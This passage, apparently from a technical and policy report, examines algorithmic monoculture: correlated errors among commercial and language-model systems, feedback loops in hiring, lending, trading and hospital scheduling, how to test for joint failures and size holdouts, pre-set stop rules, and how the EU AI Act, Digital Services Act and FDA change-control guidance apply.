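- **A preference for weaker competition.** The firm that hires second does better on average if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

Under these conditions, however accurate the private rankings are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm will choose regardless of what the other does. Yet their hires would be better in total if both used private rankings, because a firm that hires second from a shared ranking has to take its second choice. With a private ranking, it often still gets its first choice, which draws on information the other firm didn't have.

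One of the paper's models, the Mallows model, divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. In this example, three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0. The factor is 2 for private rankings, which put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and 2.17 for the algorithm, which does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

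| The firm uses | Its rival uses a private ranking | Its rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A private ranking | 6.21 | 6.15 |
| The algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it and get 6.18 each instead of 6.21.

That loss is tiny, and others in the paper are small too. The loss reaches about 4% in one example with three candidates, and in another with three firms the average hire is worth 0.551 instead of 0.552. An algorithm that is much more accurate than the private rankings improves the total even when everyone uses it. The conditions also do not always hold. In one standard ranking model, sharing makes no difference, and with 15 candidates and a certain pattern of errors, a firm does better by using the same ranking as its competitor. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a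 related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

### Who gains and who loses when places are limited

Unlike the five lenders, which can approve any number of people, an employer has a fixed number of jobs. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market with many firms and more applicants than jobs. Each firm makes offers to everyone who scores above its cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. The cutoffs adjust until all the jobs are filled.

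In this model, the same number of people end up without a job whether firms share an algorithm or judge independently. With a shared algorithm, anyone above the cutoff at one firm is above it at all of them, so every successful applicant gets their first choice. When firms judge independently, successful applicants have fewer offers to choose from, so more of them take a job at a firm they like less.

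Firms and some of the strongest applicants do worse when firms share an algorithm. When firms judge applicants independently, a strong applicant has another chance to score highly at each one. With many firms, almost all the jobs then go to the best applicants, as long as extreme errors are rare enough. If a shared algorithm underrates a strong applicant, that applicant gets the same low score at every firm that uses it. Sharing an algorithm also reduces the advantage of people who are able to send many applications.

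Raghavan, who co-authored the 2021 theorem, and Hedden defend monoculture against several common objections in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). They argue that monoculture increases systemic rejection only if separate algorithms would create more openings, as they do for the five lenders. They also note that human recruiters share biases, so replacing them doesn't necessarily replace independent judgements. In their simulations, one algorithm that averaged many separate assessments chose better candidates than firms using those assessments separately, though it may be too expensive to build.

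They find the loss of exploration more troubling. If an applicant makes a poor first impression on a shared platform, the platform may stop showing that person to anyone. Separate systems are more likely to give the person another chance by accident. In simulations of 1,000 choices between two options, groups that learned separately discovered the better option more often than one group that pooled everything it knew.

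### Measurements of commercial systems

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, tested whether commercial systems fail on the same cases. They used 11 data sets covering speech, facial expressions and text sentiment, and three companies' systems for each. On one set of 2,000 recordings of spoken digits, the systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If the errors had been independent, all three systems would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, or about 53. They failed together on 12.9%, or about 258. In all 11 data sets, the systems failed together more often than they would have with independent errors.

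Some joint failures happen because certain cases are hard for any system. Toups and colleagues found that this alone could reproduce their results if about a quarter of cases were roughly 3.5 times as error-prone as average, which they regard as an extreme assumption. Applied to the five lenders, that assumption would raise the chance that all five wrongly reject an applicant from one in 100,000 to about one in 760. A high count of joint failures therefore doesn't prove that the systems copied one another or share a component, though an applicant rejected by all five has no loan whatever the cause.

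Improvements to individual systems did little to help people whom every system failed. When a system improved, only 10% of its newly correct answers were on cases that the other two systems got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of its earlier errors. An operator who sees each system's accuracy rise can't assume that the number of cases that all the systems get wrong is falling as fast.

In the study's medical example, two dermatologists judging photographs of skin lesions overlapped in their successes and failures even more than two AI models did. But the models' overlap depended on skin tone. Both models failed on the same photograph 8.2 percentage points more often for the darkest skin than they would if their errors were independent, and 1.5 points less often for the lightest skin. The dermatologists' overlap did not differ significantly by skin tone.

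*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that screened people with online games from one supplier, pymetrics. The pymetrics models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If decisions were independent at that rate, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would be rejected from all four, but 10% were. Of those who applied for ten, 4% were rejected from all ten.

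The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them. But people usually apply for similar jobs, and within a realistic range of positions, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models had been independent.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed a study that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, and found that the rejections were consistent with firms deciding independently. This is weaker support for blaming the shared supplier than it seems, because the earlier study designed its applications to be about equally appealing, which left employers with few reasons to agree on whom to reject. The pymetrics models also reused one set of game results for up to 330 days, so one poor set of results could affect an applicant's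 chances at several jobs. The data don't measure how well people would have done the work, so nobody knows how many of the rejections were mistakes.

### Do language models from different companies differ?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking among the wrong answers at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy.

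Random picking is a lenient baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If 80% of wrong responses go to one option and 10% to each of the other two, two independent models will agree 66% of the time when both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a stricter baseline, with other models used to estimate how often wrong answers to each question coincide.

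Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés. If 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants and chose independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used up to 20 different language models, about 20% got none, though some of these applicants may have been poor candidates. As Peng and Garg predicted, successful applicants got jobs they liked better when all firms used one model. The firms did best when they used the latest model from each AI developer. These models made more similar errors than randomly selected models, but their higher accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

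The overlap persists in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The formula given earlier for search-based assistants whose reports share a source implies that three such judges provide as much evidence as about 1.4 independent ones. Adjusting for how hard weaker models found each question barely changed the correlation between leading models, so that kind of difficulty does not explain it.

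Other tasks give similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Majority voting brought less than half the improvement it would have if the models' errors had been independent, and no combination of models beat the best single model.

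Questions without a correct answer need a different measure. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with identical texts scoring 1. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from different companies both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. The researchers suggested shared training data or contamination with generated text as possible causes but did not test either.

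Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found this evidence weaker than it looked. Answers to the same request resemble each other even when they express different ideas, and 20% to 32% of pairs of such answers scored above 0.8 for similarity. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained. In a test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of metaphors about time compared it to a river, but time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics. Changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers. Neither study collected answers from people, so it is unknown whether the models' answers are more alike than human writers' would be.

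### Automated trading

In financial markets, automated decisions change prices, which other programs read within seconds. The best-documented case is the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, which the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed in a joint report that September. A mutual fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

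High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them rapidly with each other. Volume rose, so the program sold faster. If each contract it sold led to *m* trades in the next minute, the program would sell 0.09 × *m* more, giving the loop a gain above 1 once *m* exceeded about 11. The futures price fell by 3% in four minutes. Many firms' trading systems were set to pause after a sharp price move, so buyers withdrew together. An automatic five-second halt on the futures exchange broke the loop, and prices began to recover. Researchers disagree about how much of the crash the original sell order caused.

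These episodes did not require modern AI, but the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that AI could make such episodes worse if many firms relied on the same few models or data sources, took similar positions and then sold together under stress. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national authorities, reported in October 2025 that most of them were still at an early stage of monitoring the use of AI in finance. These warnings do not show that shared AI models have already caused a crash.

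### Running the test

Toups and colleagues' method needs only the systems' answers and a set of cases with known outcomes:

1. Give every system the same cases. The correct answers must come from outside the systems, for example from investigations. Kim and colleagues found that a language model used as the judge overrates weaker models, because it marks their answers as correct when it makes the same mistakes.
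2. Build a table with a row for each case and a column for each system, and mark every failure.
3. Multiply the systems' error rates together, then by the number of cases, to get the joint failures expected under independence. Compare this with the actual count.
4. Repeat the comparison separately for easy and hard cases, and for each group of people affected.
5. Run the test again after every major update and at least once a year.

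Suppose an insurer tests two fraud detectors on 2,000 investigated claims, which staff had sorted into routine and difficult ones beforehand.

| Claims | Number | Main system's errors | Second system's errors | Expected joint errors | Actual joint errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1,600 | 80 | 120 | 6 | 15 |
| Difficult | 400 | 120 | 180 | 54 | 75 |
| All, ignoring difficulty | 2,000 | 200 | 300 | 30 | 90 |

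The two systems make 90 joint errors, three times the 30 that independence predicts. Allowing for the difficulty of the cases raises the expected number to 60, so difficulty explains about half of the excess. The remaining 30 joint errors are far too many to be chance and suggest a shared weakness, such as a common data supplier. The second system can therefore flag only 110 of the main system's 200 errors, rather than the 170 the insurer might have expected.

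A year later, the main system makes 160 errors on a comparable set of claims and the second makes 240. Both have improved, and the expected number of joint errors, ignoring difficulty, has fallen to 19. If the actual number is 85, almost none of the improvement has been on claims that both get wrong.

With many systems, cases in which all of them fail the same person may be too rare to count. If five lenders each wrongly rejected 10% of good applicants, independently of one another, all five would reject only one good applicant in 100,000, and a sample of 2,000 would probably contain none. Each pair of lenders, however, would be expected to share 20 wrongful rejections in that sample, so a much higher count would reveal a strong overlap. Lenders can't see their competitors' decisions, so a regulator, a credit agency or a common supplier would have to run the test. The tester would also need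 some randomly approved loans to cover the applicants whom every lender refuses.

### What a different system costs

The most accurate second system may be a poor check, and a more independent one may raise many false alarms. Figures from Hossain and colleagues allow a rough comparison of two candidates for checking a main system that makes 80 errors in 1,000 two-way decisions. One is as accurate as the main system, and its errors have a correlation of 0.56 with the main system's. The other is a small open-weight model that is right only 66% of the time, but the correlation between its errors and the main system's is only 0.07.

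| Second system | Main system's errors it repeats | Errors it can flag | Disagreements to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, similar errors | 48 | 32 | 65 |
| Less accurate, different errors | 36 | 44 | 348 |

The weaker model flags 12 more errors but creates about 283 more disagreements, or roughly 25 extra reviews for each extra error found. That may be worthwhile for a cancer diagnosis but not for a product recommendation.

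Letting the systems vote avoids the reviews, but weaker models can then outvote a better one. On one of Hossain and colleagues' data sets, a majority vote of the three leading models was 93.3% accurate, compared with 91.5% for a mixed group of six leading and five weaker models. On another, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% compared with 68.0%. An operator should therefore test voting rules on a small set of cases with trusted answers before choosing one for new cases.

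Making the second system work differently can be cheaper than buying a weaker one. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), language models translated each programming task into two formal specifications, which software can check for equivalence. When both were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time if they used the same formal language and 21.9% if they used different ones. On a second set of tasks, the figure fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. An insurer could apply the same idea by giving one detector the claim form and the other the payment history. It should run the joint-failure test before paying for both, to find out whether their errors differ.

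## Monitoring a live system and meeting legal duties

A test for shared errors measures several systems at one moment, but a feedback loop may take months to appear. An operator therefore needs measurements that start before launch and continue for as long as the system runs. Some of these measurements cannot be made later, because once a system has influenced everyone, there is no unaffected group left to compare against.

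Suppose a hospital network has a million appointments a year, and patients miss 5% of them. Its software flags the 4% of appointments that patients seem most likely to miss, and the network double-books those slots. Half of the flagged patients turn up, and some then face a long wait and skip their next visit. The missed visit goes into the patient's file, which the software uses for its next prediction.

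### Simulating the loop before launch

*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to look for slow loops at the design stage. The developer supplies the model, the rule that turns its predictions into decisions, and an estimate of how people and records respond to those decisions. A simulation then runs this cycle repeatedly. If the developer doesn't know how strong a response is, the simulation tries several values.

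For a lender, they ran all 768 combinations of two lending rules, eight estimates of what a default costs the bank, four sizes of credit-score gain after repayment, four sizes of credit-score loss after default, and three patterns of response. They repeated each combination until the margin of error was below 5% of the average result, which took about nine runs each.

Each run gets a score for how far the gap between two groups grows. If the gap starts at 2 percentage points and then moves to 4, 9 and 5, the average increase over the starting gap is 3 points, counting the start, and the maximum increase is 7. A regression then estimates how much of the variation in the scores each setting explains.

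| Simulated system | Gap measured | Average change during the run | Most influential setting | Variation it explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Approval rates of Black and white applicants | Up by 3.2% | Lending rule | 77% |
| Opioid risk scores | Average scores of men and women | 0.3% to 2.9% | Type of model | 97% |
| Police patrols | Districts' shares of predicted hot spots | 0.7% to 21.5% | Share of crime discovered outside hot spots | 69% |

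The last two columns suggest what to measure after launch. A police department would start with the share of crime that comes to light outside its hot spots. The hospital network could run simulations in which double-booking leaves a patient's chance of missing the next visit unchanged, raises it by 2 percentage points or raises it by 5. If the gap between groups grows only in the 5-point simulation, the network should first measure how much double-booking actually changes that chance.

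Testing every combination of settings can be slow. For the lender, She and colleagues tested 33 combinations, chosen so that every pair of values appeared together at least once. This gave a similar ranking of settings in six minutes instead of 2.3 hours.

The scores measure only how much a gap grows. A lending rule that starts with a 20-point gap and keeps it scores zero, while one whose gap grows from 2 points to 6 has a maximum increase of 4. In the lending study, a rule that maximised profit scored better than one that gave equal approval rates to applicants who would repay, but that doesn't show that its gap was smaller. The maximum increase also can't be negative, so random variation alone produces some apparent growth. A developer should run the simulation once with the response switched off and subtract that result.

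The ranking also depends on the values tried, since a setting that varies little in the simulation can't explain much. She and her colleagues did not check their results against a real system. Their lending and policing results agreed with earlier mathematical studies, but this is weak confirmation because they had used the same studies to build the simulations.

### Recording a baseline and sizing the holdout

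Before launch, the network runs the software silently for three months. For each group of patients, it records missed appointments, prediction errors, waiting times and the share of patients the software would have double-booked. A recommender's baseline would also include measures of variety, and an operator with several systems would add a joint-failure test. The network keeps copies of the launch version and the records that version read. If an older tool was already influencing bookings, the network should note that the baseline includes that tool's effects.

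Starting at launch, the network randomly assigns 1% of appointments to a holdout that it never double-books. The software still scores these appointments, but staff don't see the scores. The holdout contains 10,000 appointments a year. The network would otherwise have double-booked about 400 of them. Patients will miss about 200 of those 400, leaving roughly 200 slots empty that double-booking would have filled.

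The standard error, which measures how much an estimated rate typically varies by chance, is

√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]

where *p* is the rate and *n* is the number of cases. With a 5% error rate and 10,000 cases, it is 0.22 percentage points. Patients who need an interpreter make up 2% of appointments, so the holdout contains only 200 of theirs. Their standard error is 1.54 points, about seven times as large. The last column below gives the difference between the holdout and all other appointments that the network would have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level.

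| Holdout | Cases | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) | Detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients, one year | 10,000 | 0.22 | ±0.4 | 0.6 |
| All patients, one month | 833 | 0.76 | ±1.5 | 2.1 |
| Interpreter patients, one year | 200 | 1.54 | ±3.0 | 4.3 |
| Interpreter patients, 9.5% held out | 1,900 | 0.50 | ±1.0 | 1.5 |

With a uniform 1% holdout, the error rate for interpreter patients could almost double before the network had a good chance of noticing. Holding out 9.5% of their appointments largely solves this and adds only 1,700 cases. When the network calculates an overall error rate, it must give interpreter patients' cases less weight, because it has deliberately sampled them at a higher rate.

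These figures assume that the network draws appointments independently. A patient held out today may have had a double-booked visit last month, so measuring a slow loop requires holding out the same patients throughout. Repeat visits by one patient are partly redundant, so the formula given earlier for reports that share a source also applies. If 2,500 patients make four visits each and the correlation between one patient's visits is 0.2, the 10,000 appointments provide as much information as 6,250 independent ones, and the standard error rises to 0.28 points.

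Double-booking also delays other people in the same waiting room, including those in the holdout. To measure that effect, the network has to hold out whole clinics. Suppose it holds out ten clinics with 1,000 appointments each, and the correlation between appointments at the same clinic is 0.01. Those 10,000 appointments give only about as much information as 910 independent ones, and the standard error rises to 0.72 points. The network should choose which unit to hold out based on how far the software's effects spread.

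### Logging what descends from the system's own outputs

For each prediction, the log should record the software version, the inputs, the score, the probability of any random choice, and what staff then did. It should also flag any input that an earlier output may have influenced. In the hospital network, a missed visit is flagged if the same patient's previous visit was double-booked.

Suppose that 6,000 of the year's 50,000 missed visits, or 12%, carry the mark. Double-booking may not have caused all 6,000, since the software picks people who often miss appointments. To find out whether the marked records affect the scores, the network can train the next version twice, with and without them, and compare the results. If hardly any patient's score changes, the path is probably weak. The version trained without the marked records is only for diagnosis, because it would have too little data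 on the patients most likely to miss visits.

If the share of marked records drops suddenly while the software is making as many decisions as before, there is a fault in the log. Usually someone has added a data source or renamed a field without carrying the marks across.

### Alarms that mislead

Overall accuracy is a poor way for the network to detect problems. Patients miss 5% of appointments, so software that predicted perfect attendance would also be wrong 5% of the time. If the error rate for patients who use interpreters doubled from 5% to 10%, the overall error rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points, less than half the standard error of the holdout. Long waits may even improve accuracy by causing the missed appointments that the software predicted.

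Average engagement can rise because dissatisfied users have left. Suppose 500 users of a news site click on 10% of what they see and another 500 click on 2%, for an average of 6%. If 400 of the second group stop using the site, the average rises to 8.7%, even though nobody clicks more often.

Agreement with human reviewers is equally ambiguous, because reviewers may have learned the system's errors, as Glickman and Sharot's participants did.

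Slow loops can also escape the standard check on a new release, which compares it with the previous one. Suppose each monthly release double-books interpreter patients 0.3 percentage points more often than the last, and the network investigates any change above 1 point. After a year the rate is 3.6 points higher, but no release has triggered an investigation. A side-by-side trial of two versions is also weakened because both read files that earlier versions have already changed.

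The network should therefore also compare each release with the launch version on the same patients. The launch version will go out of date, so a growing difference may reflect a real change in how patients behave. If attendance has changed just as much in the holdout, the double-booking probably didn't cause the change.

Dobbe and colleagues suggest borrowing engineers' methods for modelling a machine from data gathered while a controller is running it. They caution that outside influences and slow responses make social systems harder to model. The network could try a simple version by randomly raising or lowering each clinic's double-booking threshold slightly every few months, then measuring the effect on later attendance.

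### Deciding in advance when to stop

People who have spent months on a system will find reasons to keep it running, so the network should set its limits before launch and name someone who can enforce them. Its rules might look like this:

| Monthly measurement | Limit | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Missed visits among other patients, compared with the holdout | Gap more than 3 standard errors above zero | Suspend double-booking and roll back |
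| Scores after retraining with and without marked records | More than 10% of patients change by over 5 points | Pause retraining |
| Double-booking of interpreter patients, compared with the launch version | More than 1 point higher | Pause retraining and investigate |
| Training records with no known origin | More than 2% | Pause retraining until staff repair the log |

Limits that are too tight produce frequent false alarms. An operator who checks ten independent measurements a month at the usual 5% significance level has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm each month. With a limit of three standard errors, the chance is about 28% over a whole year. Real problems take longer to detect with the wider limit, so a tighter one may be better for measurements that concern serious harm.

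Pausing retraining doesn't stop feedback loops in which a system looks up data shaped by its earlier decisions. The hospital software would still read the missed visits in patients' files, and the operator of a search-based assistant would need to freeze or clean the search index.

Rolling back leaves a similar gap, because the old version will read records that the newer one changed. The network needs a dated copy of the affected fields, or a way to hide marked entries from the software. The network should rehearse a rollback before launch. If the restored version doesn't reproduce its old scores on the old records, the copy is incomplete.

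### The EU AI Act

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Their developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. High-risk systems include those used for credit scoring, for hiring, or as safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. The hospital network's booking software would probably not count as high-risk.

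Nobody has to comply with Article 15(4) yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept its wording but postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. For listed uses such as credit scoring, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether routine retraining counts as a significant design change.

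Even once it applies, the article will miss several of the loops described earlier:

- **Static models.** A frozen risk score doesn't continue to learn. Article 10 partly fills this gap, since it requires developers to examine training data for bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs.
- **Search-time loops.** An assistant's index can change while its model stays the same, and the wording does not settle whether that is learning.
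- **Loops between firms.** The duty falls on each system's developer, who may be unable to see how another lender reacts to a missed payment.
- **Narrowing without bias.** The article concerns biased outputs, so a loss of variety that disadvantages no particular group may not count.

The duty to monitor systems after sale is broader. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, which reproduces the amended text, providers must collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems, which could cover some feedback loops between firms. But the duty excludes sensitive operational data held by police forces. That could include patrol logs, which an investigator would need to trace a feedback loop in policing.

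The 2026 amendment did not postpone Article 72, so as written the article has applied since 2 August 2026. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert gives the same date for AI in regulated products in its entry *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*. Article 72's practical effect is doubtful for now, because the rules that define a high-risk system, and the requirements that monitoring is meant to check, start later. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. Article 15(4) cannot be enforced before its start date, and Article 72 is unlikely to be enforced before then.

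From the same dates in 2027 and 2028, organisations that use high-risk systems must keep automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for many slow feedback loops. A lender with three-year loans would need to keep its logs for the full three years to connect a default with the interest rate that may have caused it.

The European Union also widened a permission that is useful for finding feedback loops. In exceptional cases, operators may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct serious bias, even in systems that are not high-risk. The text mentions cases where outputs influence later inputs. Strict safeguards apply, and the provision does not require anyone to look for bias.

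### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to online intermediaries of all sizes, but its duties on systemic risk cover only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these services to assess their systemic risks every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children, and the assessment must consider how recommender systems contribute to them. Article 35 requires measures to reduce the risks, and Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit.

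These duties already apply, whether or not a model keeps learning, so a static recommender that narrows what people see could be covered if the narrowing creates a systemic risk. When AI is part of such a platform, the 2026 amendment also makes these assessments and audits the starting point for checking that AI under the AI Act. The Commission's AI Office can still investigate and order a company to preserve the data the office needs.

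Smaller platforms are exempt from these duties, though they have others under the Act, and most internal company systems fall outside it. Each platform assesses only its own service, so a loop that runs from one site to another may not appear in any assessment. The Act also doesn't require a holdout or a fixed baseline, so a platform that compares each year only with the previous one could miss gradual change, just as the hospital network could with its monthly releases.

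The European Commission has begun to enforce the Act. In May 2024 it opened proceedings against Meta over concerns that included "rabbit-hole" effects on children using Facebook and Instagram, though this does not mean it has found a breach. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, so it did not test the rules on risk assessment.

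### US rules on planned changes to medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, and a significant change to a device can require a new review. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how makers of AI devices can get updates approved in advance. The plan covers the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and what their effects would be (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application for each, but other modifications may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

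Stop rules fit well in such a plan, but approving the plan could also mean approving a harmful loop in advance. For example, a hospital alert retrained on successfully treated patients may stop warning about similar ones. If the plan's validation test uses recent patients, who also received early treatment, the new version's low risk predictions look accurate and the update passes. The manufacturer should specify test data that account for the effect of treatment, such as data from the control group of a trial.

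The approach is of little use for a static model, because its manufacturer has no updates to plan. It also covers changes to only one manufacturer's device, so a hospital would have to check for interactions between devices itself, such as those between the kidney-injury and mortality models that Vaid's team simulated. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA as saying that its guidance creates no legally enforceable responsibilities. The FDA therefore can't penalise a company merely for ignoring the recommendations, but it can act if the company makes a change that requires a new application without submitting one.
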